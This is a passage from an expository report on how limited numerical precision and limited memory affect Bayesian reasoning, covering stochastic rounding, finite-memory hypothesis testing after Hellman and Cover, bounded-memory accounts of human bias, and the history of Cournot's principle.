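Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, largely fixes this. *The Positive Effects of Stochastic Rounding in Numerical Algorithms* (2022) defines the usual version, in which the chance of rounding up equals the fraction of the gap that lies below the number. A total of −99.6 dB is four tenths of the way from −100 to −99, so it rounds up with probability 0.4. On average, each observation then adds 0.4 dB and 1,000 observations add 400 dB. The standard deviation after 1,000 observations is the square root of 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 15 dB, so about 19 runs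 in 20 end within 31 dB of the right answer. A cruder version rounds up or down with equal probability, which would add 500 dB on average.

The advantage of randomized rounding grows with the number of observations. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worst-case error in a sum of n numbers grows in proportion to n with ordinary rounding, but that with randomized rounding the error grows, with high probability, only in proportion to the square root of n. In the example, ordinary rounding would lose 40,000 dB over 100,000 observations, while randomized rounding would give an error of about 155 dB. The survey mainly covers a variant that limits the number of random bits. With three bits, the chance of rounding up must be a multiple of 1/8, so 0.4 becomes 3/8 or 1/2 and part of the bias returns.

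A drawback of randomized rounding is that two reasoners with the same prior and evidence will usually end with different beliefs, and a difference of 15 dB is a factor of about 30 in the odds. Storing the leftover fraction of a decibel separately would avoid the randomness, but a reasoner with room for only a few belief states may not have the memory for it. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) mentions a processor, the Colossus IPU, that can apply randomized rounding when shortening 32-bit results to 16 bits. One use is in training neural networks, where the adjustments shrink as training goes on and ordinary rounding may discard them.

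### A prior of one in a googolplex

At ordinary magnitudes, a double is far more precise than a 1 dB grid. Near −100 dB, neighbouring values are about 10^-14 dB apart, so rounding would lose only extraordinarily weak evidence. The gap grows with the magnitude of the number, though, and is enormous for priors as extreme as one in a googolplex.

Odds of one to a googolplex have a base-10 logarithm of −10^100. A double can hold numbers up to about 10^308, but its fraction has only 52 bits, so neighbouring doubles near 10^100 are about 2 × 10^84 apart. An observation a billion times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false adds 9 to the base-10 log odds, and the sum rounds back to the original value. Even the rounding error in storing the prior, about 10^83, is far larger than 9.

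Numerical analysts call this absorption. Randomized rounding doesn't help in practice, because the chance of rounding up would be about 5 in 10^84, and the belief would then jump by 2 × 10^84. The loss hardly matters for a single claim, since −10^100 + 9 and −10^100 are both extremely low. It matters when the reasoner compares two such claims. If both start at −10^100 and only the first receives the observation, the first should become a billion times more probable than the second, but the stored numbers are identical, so the claims seem equally probable.

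Subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers is called cancellation, because the digits they share cancel and leave mostly rounding error. It also occurs when someone multiplies a huge payoff by a tiny probability. Suppose a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and a leverage penalty, together with other doubts, puts the probability that he will do so at 10^-10 divided by a googolplex. The expected number of lives saved is then 10^-10. Neither factor fits in a double, so the program has to add their base-10 logarithms:

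> 10^100 + (−10^100 − 10) = −10

A double can't distinguish −10^100 − 10 from −10^100, so the program gets 0 instead of −10 and calculates one expected life, ten billion times too many. If an earlier calculation left one of the logarithms a single step too high, the program would get 2 × 10^84, again regardless of the −10, and the expected number of lives would be 10^(2 × 10^84).

Exact integer arithmetic avoids both errors, since the exponent 10^100 fits in 333 bits. Cancelling the googolplex algebraically before calculating also works if the probability is given by a formula containing the payoff. Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the reasoner estimated the probability separately, because nobody knows the exponent of such a prior to 100 digits, and changing its 17th digit by one changes the expected number of lives by a factor of 10^(10^84).

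### How few digits are enough in practice

Engineers have tested low-precision Bayesian reasoning on less extreme problems. Tschiatschek and colleagues studied Bayesian network classifiers, programs that combine the probabilities of many features to classify an item. To read a handwritten digit, for example, such a program takes each of the ten possible digits, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the pixel shades given that digit, and picks the digit with the highest total. The researchers trained the classifiers in 64-bit double precision and then shortened every stored logarithm. On digits from American postal codes, classifiers with four bits for the exponent and one for the fraction were nearly as accurate as the originals. Speech sounds and a second set of digits needed slightly longer fractions. Overall, 6 to 10 bits per number were enough.

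The exponent bits mattered most. Classifiers trained specifically to separate the classes proved almost as robust as the others, although the researchers had expected them to be less robust because they contain more probabilities close to 0 and 1. However, *On Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters* (Tschiatschek and Pernkopf, 2015) later reports that rounding changes more of these classifiers' decisions at very low precision, though they classify better than the others at all but the lowest precisions.

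Their expectation came from a theorem by Chan and Darwiche. If θ is a stored probability for a yes-or-no variable and p is the probability that the network calculates from it, a small error in θ changes p by at most

> p(1 − p) ÷ (θ(1 − θ))

times that error. With θ at 10^-6 and p at 1/2, the factor can reach 250,000. On the log-odds scale, however, a small change in p counts as that change divided by p(1 − p), and the same holds for θ, so the factor becomes 1. An error of one decibel in a stored log odds can therefore move the answer by at most one decibel. The theorem covers an error in only one stored number, while shortening a classifier disturbs all of them, so it takes experiments to find the combined effect.

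Learning at low precision is harder than classifying. In *Parameter Learning of Bayesian Network Classifiers Under Computational Constraints*, Tschiatschek and Pernkopf tested a standard method that adjusts the stored logarithms after each example, then rescales them so that the probabilities add up to 1. When they added simulated rounding noise to the rescaling, the classifier no longer learned properly. They replaced the method with 10-bit counters of how often each thing had occurred and a table for converting counts into logarithms. When a counter fills up, the program halves it and the others in its group. Across about two dozen datasets, classifiers trained by counting were usually less than two percentage points less accurate than those trained at full precision, and never more than about four.

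Halving the counts is risky for rare events because the program rounds down. An event seen once has a count of 1, and the next halving turns it into 0. The accuracy scores would hardly show this, since they count correct answers over mostly ordinary cases. The smallest stored probabilities were about one in a thousand for the postal digits that Tschiatschek and colleagues used to illustrate their method. These experiments show that storing logarithms in a few bits is enough to rank common alternatives, but they do not test whether a program could judge a claim with a probability of 10^-10.

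*The Logarithmic Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine* (Turck, Harabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that stores each probability as a whole number n from 0 to 255, standing for 2^(−n/8). Each step is about 0.4 dB, and the smallest storable probability is 2.5 × 10^-10, or −96 dB. The chip multiplies probabilities by adding their n values, and any sum above 255 is stored as 255, so no hypothesis reaches zero. But hypotheses with true scores of 10^-12 and 10^-20 are both stored as 255 and tie, although they are 80 dB apart. The code is also coarse near 1, with no value between 0.917 and 1.

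They compared this design with stochastic computing, in which a stream of random bits represents a probability by its share of ones. Multiplying two such streams takes very little circuitry, but a probability of 10^-6 produces a one only about once in a million bits. They tested both designs on identifying a sleeper's stage of sleep every five seconds from brain and muscle signals. People seldom change stage within five seconds, so each change has a low prior that the signals have to overcome. In simulations, the logarithmic design was right 73% of the time and an 8-bit stochastic design at most 65%. A 16-bit stochastic version could reach 72%, but was at 70% after 10,000 clock cycles, while the logarithmic design needs one cycle. Both designs reached 90% on recognising hand gestures, where low probabilities matter less.

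All the sleep data came from one healthy person, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others, but the direction of the effect agrees with the arithmetic. The logarithmic design did worse than the other design when memory errors flipped stored bits. Flipping the highest bit of n changes the probability by a factor of 2^16, or 48 dB.

### Which probabilities a machine can hold at all

More memory and better number formats would fix all the problems described so far. Computable analysis, a branch of mathematics, studies the limits that would remain for a computer with unlimited time and memory. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* applies it to credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A number is computable if some program can, given any n, produce a fraction within 2^-n of it. Every fraction is computable, including one over a googolplex, so computability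 sets no minimum on priors.

A program that receives a credence only as a series of approximations can't always tell whether it is zero. An approximation of 0 that is accurate to within 2^-100 is consistent with a credence of either 0 or 2^-200. Requesting more digits can show that the credence is above zero, but no finite number of digits can show that it is exactly zero. A reasoner who has seen only zeros so far therefore has no grounds to treat the claim as impossible.

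Lopez-Wild's main result concerns infinitely many possibilities, such as a lottery with a ticket for every whole number, each equally likely to win. No ticket can have a probability above zero, or enough of them together would exceed 1. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow such a lottery by giving each ticket probability 0 and the whole set probability 1. That requires giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Lopez-Wild argues that no computer can hold such credences. Suppose a machine learns which tickets are in a set one at a time and has to estimate the probability that the set contains the winner. If the set stops after a million tickets, the right answer is 0, and if it contains every ticket, the right answer is 1, so any estimate the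 machine gives at that point is off by at least 1/2 in one of the two cases.

Lopez-Wild concludes that any bounded reasoner with coherent credences must obey countable additivity. His argument depends on how sets are described to the machine. If each set is labelled as either a finite list or everything except a finite list, a very simple program can output 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second, which satisfies finite additivity but not countable additivity. He defends his choice of description as the standard one in mathematics. That is reasonable for arbitrary sets, but it doesn't support a conclusion about every bounded reasoner.

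Lopez-Wild also notes that updating on evidence is not always computable. It is computable in the cases worked here because they have a finite list of hypotheses, computable priors and likelihoods, and evidence with a probability above zero. Updating then takes only multiplication, addition and division, which a program can carry out to any accuracy.

If a reasoner accepts countable additivity and considers infinitely many rival hypotheses, all but finitely many of their priors must fall below any given positive threshold. A list of 16-bit probabilities would round the smallest of these priors to 0. The reasoner can avoid this by storing a rule instead. For example, a short program using exact integers can return −n as the base-2 logarithm of the nth hypothesis's prior, for every n, without rounding any prior to 0.

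## Learning with a limited number of belief states

The formats described so far let a reasoner keep a running total of the evidence, even if rounding distorts it. A reasoner with only five or ten belief states can't keep one, because its current state is its only record of what it has seen. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out how well the best reasoner of this kind can do.

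In this problem, a claim is either true or false, and independent observations arrive one at a time. The reasoner knows how probable each kind of observation is if the claim is true and if it is false. A fixed rule, which may involve chance, determines the next belief state from the current state and the new observation. Each state has an answer, "true" or "false", and the reasoner's error is the long-run probability that its answer is wrong.

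Suppose the evidence is a series of flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Each head adds 1.76 dB to the log-odds of the claim, and each tail subtracts the same amount. If the claim is true, 1,000 flips give about 600 heads and 400 tails, for a net gain of 352 dB, and a learner that could count the heads and tails would hardly ever be wrong. A learner with only five belief states, starting from even odds, is wrong at least 16.5% of the time, however many flips it sees.

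### Steps along a row

The learner that Hellman and Cover designed has S states in a row. State 1, at the left end, answers "false" and state S, at the right end, answers "true". It follows these rules:

- Between the ends, it steps right on the observation that most strongly favours the claim, steps left on the observation that counts most strongly against it, and ignores everything else.
- At the right end, more evidence for the claim changes nothing. On the strongest evidence against, the learner steps back with a small probability and otherwise stays where it is.
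- The left end works the same way in reverse, with a small exit probability of its own.

With the coin, heads move the learner right and tails move it left. Over a long time, it must step from state 2 to state 3 as often as from state 3 to state 2. If the claim is true, heads are 1.5 times as common as tails, so the learner must spend 1.5 times as long in state 3 as in state 2 for the steps to balance. If the claim is false, it spends 2/3 as long there. The odds on the claim are therefore 1.5 ÷ (2/3) = 2.25 times as high in state 3 as in state 2, and the same ratio holds for every pair of neighbouring states.

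This factor, called gamma (γ), is the largest likelihood ratio that one observation can provide for the claim, multiplied by the largest that one can provide against it. For the coin it is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 3.5 dB. With even prior odds, the five states therefore stand for odds of −7, −3.5, 0, 3.5 and 7 dB. The state at the right end stands for the same odds as four heads in a row would give, even if the learner has watched a million flips.

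The rare exits leave these values unchanged, because the exit probability is the same whether the claim is true or false and cancels out of the ratio. They reduce error by keeping the learner at the two ends, where its answers are most reliable, nearly all the time. If a contrary flip moves it out of an end state only one time in 100, it spends about 99% of its time at the ends and has an error of 16.7%. A learner that always steps back after a contrary flip has an error of 27.5%. One that starts in the middle and never leaves an end state has an error of 30.8%, because it stays at whichever end it reaches first.

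Making exits rarer brings the error arbitrarily close to 16.5% but never to it, so there is no best learner. Rarer exits also make the learner slower. With an exit chance of one in 100, a five-state learner at the wrong end takes about 400 flips on average to reach the correct end. With an exit chance of one in 10,000, it takes about 40,000.

### The smallest possible error

If the claim starts at even odds, the limit is

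> minimum error = 1 ÷ (1 + √(γ^(S − 1)))

For the coin, this gives 40% with two states, which a learner achieves by repeating the last flip. It gives 16.5% with five states and 2.5% with ten.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey of the field, sketch the proof that no other design does better. Give each state a likelihood ratio, the share of time the learner spends there if the claim is true divided by the share if it is false, and put the states in order of this ratio. Neighbours in this order can differ by a factor of at most γ, since only the observations can make the learner's movements depend on the truth. The highest ratio is therefore at most γ^(S − 1) times the lowest. If a is the probability of accepting the claim when it is false and b is the probability of rejecting it when it is true, this implies

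> ((1 − a) ÷ a) × ((1 − b) ÷ b) ≤ γ^(S − 1)

Setting a and b equal gives the formula for the minimum error.

The formula depends on how strong the strongest observations are, but not on how often they occur. A learner with unlimited time and few states therefore does best to wait for the strongest observations, even if they are rare, and ignore weaker evidence, whereas a full Bayesian would update on every observation.

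### When the best learner ignores the evidence

Most claims in this report start far from even odds. The shares of time the learner spends in each state add up to 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the lowest likelihood ratio among the states is at most 1. The highest is therefore at most γ^(S − 1). If the prior odds against the claim are larger than this, the claim remains less likely than not in every state. The best answer is then always "false", and the learner would do just as well ignoring the evidence.

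The 1970 paper gives a formula for any prior, which Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, repeats. If π1 is the prior probability of the claim and π0 that of its denial, then

> minimum error = (2√(π0 × π1 × γ^(S − 1)) − 1) ÷ (γ^(S − 1) − 1)

provided that γ^(S − 1) is at least as large as the prior odds, whichever way they lean. With both priors at 1/2, this becomes the earlier formula. When γ^(S − 1) exactly equals the odds against the claim, it becomes π1, which is the error of someone who always answers "false". The two derivations therefore agree about where the threshold lies.

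For the 60/40 coin, the limits are:

| States | Minimum error at even priors | Largest prior odds against the claim that evidence could overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2.25 to 1 (3.5 dB) |
| 5 | 16.5% | 26 to 1 (14 dB) |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1,480 to 1 (32 dB) |
| 20 | 0.05% | 4.9 million to 1 (67 dB) |
| 30 | 0.0008% | 16 billion to 1 (102 dB) |

At odds of 10^10 to 1 against the claim, a learner should ignore the coin unless it has at least 30 states. Even then, the 30-state learner that makes the fewest errors overall rejects the claim 78% of the time when it is true, because accepting a false claim even occasionally would cause more errors. The rejection rate for true claims falls to 7% with 36 states and to less than 1% with 41.

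The 30-state learner is also extremely slow. To be so reluctant to accept the claim, it must leave the left end several hundred thousand times less readily than the right end. If the claim is true, it needs more than two million flips on average to get from "false" to "true". A reasoner who could keep a running total of the evidence would collect the necessary 100 dB in about 284 flips.

The required states take up little computer memory, though. Thirty states fit in 5 bits. A prior of 10^-100 needs 285 states, or 9 bits, because the number of states grows only in proportion to the odds against the claim measured in decibels. Even with a coin that lands heads either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, a reasoner needs only 2,880 states (12 bits) to take notice of a claim at 10^10 to 1 against. The threshold is a serious obstacle only for a reasoner that can use only a few states for the question.

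Stronger evidence also reduces the number of states needed. Suppose the woman who names random digits claims to get 99% of them right, and the only alternative is that she is guessing. A correct digit is then 9.9 times as probable if her claim is true, and a wrong digit is 90 times as probable if it is false. The product of these ratios, γ, is 891, or 29.5 dB, and a listener with five states can overcome odds of 10^10 to 1.

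If she claims never to miss, one wrong digit refutes her claim, so γ is infinite and two states are enough for any prior. The listener moves to the "true" state with some tiny probability after each correct digit, and moves back after any wrong digit. If that probability is one in ten billion, being in the "true" state would give him odds of 9 to 1 in favor of her claim, but he would need to hear roughly ten billion correct digits to reach that state.

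### An opponent who chooses the source

So far the observations have come from a source that never changes. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, replaced that source with an opponent who knows whether the claim is true, has seen every past observation and knows every state the learner has been in. Before each observation, the opponent picks the probability distribution that will generate it. The opponent must pick from one set of distributions if the claim is true and from another if it is false.

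The learner's best guaranteed error still depends on a single number, γ, which is now the smallest of the 1970 γ values for all pairs of one source from the "true" set and one from the "false" set. No learner with S states can guarantee an error below 1 ÷ (1 + √(γ^(S − 1))), because the opponent could use the pair with the smallest γ throughout. Managoli and Prabhakaran built a machine with S + 1 states that guarantees an error at least as low as the best possible with S states. The learner therefore needs at most one extra state to make up for the opponent's ability to adapt.

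Suppose the opponent can change the coin's chance of heads as often as he likes, within the range 0.55 to 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.35 to 0.45 if it is false. The hardest pair to tell apart is 0.55 and 0.45, so γ is (0.55 ÷ 0.45)², or about 1.49. That is 1.7 dB per state, half the figure for the 60/40 coin. The minimum error rises from 16.5% to 31% with five states and from 2.5% to 14% with ten. At prior odds of 10^10 to 1 against, the learner needs at least 59 states instead of 30 before the evidence can matter.

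In this example the two bounds are equal, and the opponent gains nothing from watching the learner. Whatever he does, the probability of heads is at least 0.55 if the claim is true and at most 0.45 if it is false, so any departure from those two values helps the learner. The same holds whenever one pair of sources is the hardest for the learner in this sense, which statisticians call a least favourable pair.

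Without such a pair, the learner may have to treat observations differently. Managoli and Prabhakaran give an example with three symbols, a, b and c. If the claim is true, all three are equally probable. If it is false, the opponent may choose any probabilities that satisfy P(a) + 2P(b) = 1/2, so he can give a or b zero probability, but not both. The best learner always steps left on c and right on b, and steps right on a only one time in three. Between the end states, a false claim then produces three times as many steps left as right, whichever probabilities the opponent chooses, while a true claim produces 4/3 as many steps right as left. Multiplying 3 by 4/3 gives γ = 4. A learner that always moved on some symbols and never on others could reach only γ = 3.

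The guarantee depends on the allowed sets. If they overlap, the opponent can use the same source for a true claim as for a false one, so γ falls to 1 and no amount of memory gives better than even chances. This would be the case with an opponent who could fake every observation. The learner also needs to keep its random choices private until it has made them. The paper leaves open how much an opponent would gain from seeing them in advance. Hiding the states as well would save the learner at most one state.

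### Learners without randomness, and learners with a clock

The rare exits require randomness, which some learners lack. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that, for any number of states, there are problems in which every deterministic machine with that many states is wrong almost half the time, while a randomized machine with two states is almost never wrong.

Randomness can help a learner with few belief states, especially when the evidence is a rare event. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 1,000 flips if a claim is true and once in a million if it is false. A two-state learner can move to "true" whenever it sees a head and, on each tail, move back to "false" with a probability of about one in 31,600. If the claim is true, another head usually arrives before the learner moves back, so it spends 97% of its time in the "true" state. If the claim is false,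 heads are so rare that it spends 97% of its time in the "false" state. A learner with ten states and no randomness does little better than guessing. After a head it sees almost nothing but tails, and within ten of them it must start repeating states, so it can't tell whether the head came twenty flips ago or twenty thousand.

However, Hellman showed that for any one problem, a machine without randomness can match the best randomized one if it gets a fixed number of extra bits, however large the memory is. With the 60/40 coin and ten states, a plain counter that always steps back from its ends has an error of 11.6%, against 2.5% for the randomized learner. Doubling the counter's states, which takes one more bit, more than makes up the difference. The rare-heads coin would require much more extra memory.

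Berg and colleagues describe a better machine without randomness, which waits for a long unbroken run of heads or of tails and then gives its final answer. Managoli and Prabhakaran describe a newer one that drops back only part of the way when a tail interrupts a run of heads. For large memories and the 60/40 coin, this newer machine needs about 28% more states than the randomized learner. Managoli and Prabhakaran proved that both machines keep their performance against an opponent who can vary the coin's bias within two separate ranges, although for the newer machine the nearest ends of the ranges must add up to 1, as 0.45 and 0.55 do.

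The limit does not apply to a learner whose rule can change with time. Before the 1970 paper, Cover had found a four-state learner whose error falls to zero, and Jack Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three. Cover's four states record the current answer and whether the current run is still unbroken. In its nth test, the learner looks for a run of heads and then a run of tails, each about log2(n) flips long. It changes its answer only when it finds a complete run.

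If the claim is true, the nth test with the 60/40 coin finds a run of heads with probability about n^-0.74 and a run of tails with probability about n^-1.32. Over all tests, the probabilities for heads add up to infinity and those for tails to a finite number, so the learner finds infinitely many runs of heads but only finitely many runs of tails. Soon after its last run of tails, it settles on "true" for good. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the claim is false, so this learner can eventually overcome any prior above zero, however low.

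The count of three or four states excludes the memory needed for a clock. The learner has to know which test it is on, and a clock that counts a billion flips takes 30 bits. Berg and colleagues therefore restrict their survey to rules that don't change over time, so that any clock must use the learner's own memory. If those 30 bits were used for ordinary states instead, the learner would have about a billion states, far more than any prior in this report requires except one as extreme as one in a googolplex.

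### Human biases as a good use of little memory

People often cling to a first impression or dismiss evidence against a view they already hold. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, Wilson (2014) proposed that such habits could be the best policy for someone with few belief states. In her model, a person receives a series of signals about which of two situations holds. The series has a fixed chance of ending after each signal, and when it does, the person must act on their current belief state.

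If the series is likely to be long, the best policy is close to the 1970 machine. The person steps up or down in the middle states and nearly always ignores contrary signals at the ends. An earlier version, Wilson (2003), explains this in terms of incentives. People prefer to be in an end state when they act, because their information is best there. But if they never left it, reaching it would be weaker evidence about the truth. Wilson also proves that a person following the best policy would never want to deviate from it, even when they receive a contrary signal in an end state.

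In one of her examples, two people see the same evidence and their beliefs move further apart. Each person has four belief states. The first starts in state 2 and the second in state 3, and both receive one low signal followed by two high ones. The low signal takes the first person to state 1, where they will probably ignore the two high signals. The second person drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. If each signal is as strong as a flip of the 60/40 coin, the first person has gone from −1.8 dB to −5.3 dB and the second from 1.8 dB to 5.3 dB. Bayes' rule would have moved both up by 1.8 dB.

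Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed.

In this model, a person can be overconfident after a little evidence and underconfident after a lot. Two heads move a five-state learner from the middle to the right end, at 7 dB, although the evidence is worth only 3.5 dB. After a thousand flips the learner is still at 7 dB at most, although the evidence may be worth 352 dB. The learner also overreacts to weak signals relative to strong ones. For the woman who claims 99% accuracy, a correct digit is worth 10 dB and a wrong one 19.5 dB, but between the end states either one moves the listener by one state.

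The model shows that these habits would make sense for a mind with very few states, but it does not show that people have them for that reason. Polarization after three signals depends on the end states being close to the starting point. With 30 states, three signals could not take anyone from the middle to an end, and both people would move up by one state. People can surely tell more than four degrees of belief apart, so the explanation requires that they set aside very little memory for any one question. That may be true of questions they seldom think about, but it is less plausible for convictions they have argued over for years.

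## Treating a very small probability as zero: Cournot's principle

Limited digits and memory can make a reasoner accidentally treat an improbable claim as impossible, and many mathematicians have recommended doing something similar deliberately. Cournot's principle, named after the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, is the rule that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. It conflicts with Cromwell's rule only if a person replaces the small probability with zero. A person can predict that an event won't happen and still record its probability as 10^-10.

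### From moral certainty to physical impossibility

The idea is older than Cournot. Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713; partly translated in Sung, 1966, *Translations from James Bernoulli*) calls a thing morally certain if its probability nearly equals complete certainty. Bernoulli's example was a probability of 999/1000, which makes anything at 1/1000 morally impossible. In decibels, these limits are about +30 and −30. Complete certainty is rare, so he thought people had to treat moral certainty as if it were complete. He wanted magistrates to fix the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges could not be biased.

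Bernoulli also needed moral certainty to apply his best-known theorem. Suppose an urn holds 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, and someone who doesn't know this draws pebbles one at a time, putting each one back. Bernoulli proved that after enough draws, the share of white pebbles drawn will very probably be close to 3/5. To conclude that the observed share is close to the true one, the person has to treat this high probability as certainty.

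Cournot's 1843 book, *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (modern translation, Cournot, 2013), gives the physical example of a cone balanced on its tip. This is logically possible, but whatever places the cone acts independently of where the exact balancing point lies, and only one of infinitely many positions will balance it. Cournot compared this to reaching blindly into an urn and taking the only white ball from among infinitely many black ones. He called such events physically impossible, which he defined as having an infinitely low probability, and wrote that this remark gave the theory of probability its objective value.

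Glenn Shafer's history *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (2006) suggests that Cournot was the first to claim that probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out events with very small probability. The French mathematician Paul Lévy stated this view most clearly in the 1920s, and his colleague Maurice Fréchet named the principle after Cournot in 1949.

No real series of trials is infinite, so anyone applying the principle has to decide how small a probability to treat as zero. Émile Borel, another French mathematician, suggested three thresholds. The last column of the table gives the number of coin flips after which every exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability below the threshold.

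| Scale | Negligible probability | Decibels | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10^-6 | −60 | 20 |
| Terrestrial | 10^-15 | −150 | 50 |
| Cosmic | 10^-50 | −500 | 167 |

The threshold must be smaller on a larger scale because an event has more opportunities to happen. If eight billion people each face a chance of 10^-6, about 8,000 of them will experience the event. If they each face a chance of 10^-15, the chance that it will happen to anybody is one in 125,000. Jaynes's prior of 10^-10 for Mr Smith's ESP is negligible on Borel's human scale but not on his terrestrial one.

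### One trial or many

Fréchet distinguished a strong form of the principle from a weak one. In the strong form, an event of very small probability that is singled out before a trial will not happen on that trial. In the weak form, such an event happens very rarely when the trial is repeated many times. Lévy, Borel and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov adopted the strong form, while Fréchet preferred the weak one.

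One of Cournot's calculations shows the difference between the strong and weak forms. An urn holds two white balls and one black, and someone makes 9,000 draws, replacing the ball each time. The number of white balls drawn will be between 5,819 and 6,181 with probability 19,999/20,000. According to the strong form, the count in the next series of 9,000 draws will fall in this range. According to the weak form, the count will fall outside it in only about one series in 20,000.

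The weak form is hard to dispute, but it doesn't justify a conclusion about any particular series. Someone who uses 9,000 draws to estimate the contents of an unknown urn has only one series and must assume that what usually happens has happened this time. Shafer argues that this step requires the strong form. Kolmogorov thought the step was reasonable only if there was some reason to believe that the case had no special features. A series that somebody reported because it looked odd would not meet this condition.

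Critics objected that improbable events do happen. The English logician John Venn called it a common mistake "to assume that a very unlikely thing will not happen at all". The German philosopher Johannes von Kries accepted Bernoulli's theorem but thought it proved only that a large deviation is as unlikely as other unlikely things, such as a long run of successes. Shafer considers this partly a quibble about words, because both sides would act as if the deviation would not happen. Bruno de Finetti agreed that people should act this way but denied that they needed a separate principle for it. He regarded probability as a degree of belief, so anyone who gives an event a tiny probability already expects it not to happen.

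De Finetti's objection is good if the probability is the reasoner's own. But the principle is more useful when the probability comes from a model that the reasoner is testing.

### Rejecting a model without a rival

Evidence never strictly contradicts a model that gives every possible result some probability. Cournot's principle gives a way to reject such a model anyway. The tester picks an event that the model makes extremely improbable, and rejects the model if the event happens. The p-values that scientists report work in much the same way.

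Suppose the 9,000 draws give 5,700 white balls. If two thirds of the balls are white, the expected number is 6,000, and a deviation of 300 or more in either direction has a probability of about 2 × 10^-11. A tester who had fixed a threshold of 10^-6 would reject the two-thirds model, even with no idea what the urn contains.

Since a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, a Bayesian can't reject a model just because it gave the result a very small probability. If the only rival is an urn that is 70% white, 5,700 white balls are about 10^30 times more probable under the two-thirds model. That is 302 dB of evidence for the two-thirds model, even though it gave a result this far off only about one chance in 50 billion. The calculation is correct, because the two-thirds model is the better of the two, but both fit the data badly. Adding a third model in which 63% of the balls are white would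 reveal the problem, if someone thought of it.

However, rejecting a model without considering its rivals can also go wrong. In the HIV example, 0.2% of uninfected donors test positive, but infection is so much rarer that only about one in 200 donors who test positive is infected. Under Bernoulli's more lenient limit of 1/100, a positive result from an uninfected donor is morally impossible, so a tester would wrongly conclude that every donor who tests positive is infected. When the woman in the opening example names twelve digits correctly, the principle rules out lucky guessing, which has a probability of 10^-12, but it doesn't help to choose between a rare ability and a hidden earpiece.

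### Some ticket wins

The best-known objection to the principle is about lotteries. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, gives the example of an old French lottery that drew five numbers from 1 to 90. There are 43,949,268 combinations, so each has a probability of about 2.3 × 10^-8, well below Borel's human threshold. Anyone who applies the principle to every combination must predict that none will come up, but one of them must.

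The problem remains even when the probability is infinitely small. For example, Cournot called it physically impossible for a disc dropped on a tiled floor to land with its centre exactly where the diagonals of a tile cross. But the centre has to land somewhere, and every other exact point was just as improbable.

In *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2018), Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy" (quoted by Shafer). They suspect that the distinguished mathematicians who repeated it were partly brushing off questions about what probability means.

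Defenders reply that the principle covers only events singled out in advance, which answers the simplest version of the objection. Someone who names one combination before the draw and predicts that it won't come up will be wrong about once in 44 million draws. Nobody named the winning combination beforehand, so its being drawn is not a counterexample to the principle.

But a computer could print a list of all 43,949,268 combinations before the draw. Every combination would then have been named in advance, and one of the predictions would certainly fail. The number of predictions therefore matters too. If someone makes N predictions and each has a probability of at most ε of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most N × ε. For a thousand predictions at 10^-6, that is at most one chance in 1,000. For 44 million predictions at 2.3 × 10^-8, the bound is about 1, so it guarantees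 nothing. Shafer answers that people have time to make only a limited number of simple predictions.

An improbable event that nobody named in advance can still serve as a test if it is simple to describe. A hundred heads in a row would make most people suspect the coin even if nobody had mentioned the possibility, just as a pack of cards in perfect order makes them doubt the shuffle. Shafer (2013), in *The historian as unifier of probability's diversity*, says that the theory of algorithmic complexity, which measures the length of descriptions in bits, makes this intuition precise, because only a few improbable events are simple enough to serve as tests.

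The reason is that there are only about two million strings of at most 20 bits, so at most about two million events can have descriptions that short. If each of these events has a probability below 10^-15, the chance that any of them happens is at most about 2 × 10^-9. "All heads" has a description that short in any ordinary language, but a typical sequence of a hundred flips takes about a hundred bits to describe.

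This reply works only if the language is fixed before the flips. Otherwise, someone could record the jumbled sequence in a notebook and then describe it in a few words as "the sequence in the notebook". Even if the language is chosen honestly, the length of a description can vary by many bits depending on the choice, as it does for the complexity penalty. The reply therefore rebuts the charge that the principle is a plain fallacy, but only by changing the principle so that a small probability is no longer enough and the user must also count the predictions or measure the descriptions.

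### Galvan's version

Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, which its author revised in 2025, turns the principle into a definition of what it means for a probability model to fit an experiment. Galvan calls an event practically certain if it happens in very nearly every trial of a long series. Let P be a model that gives a probability to every event in one trial, and let P^n be the model for n independent trials, whose probabilities come from multiplying those of the single trials. Then P governs the experiment if there is some number δ below 1 such that, for every n,

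> every event to which P^n gives a probability of at least δ is practically certain in n trials

Galvan proves that at most one model can govern an experiment. Suppose two models governed the same coin, one giving heads a 60% chance and the other a 40% chance. In 1,000 flips, the first gives "at least 500 heads" a probability within a billionth of 1, and the second does the same for "fewer than 500 heads". With enough flips, both probabilities exceed whatever δ each model needs, so both events would have to be practically certain. But they can't both happen in the same trial, so they can't both happen in nearly every trial. The general proof works the same way, using Bernoulli's theorem to show that enough trials will separate any two models.

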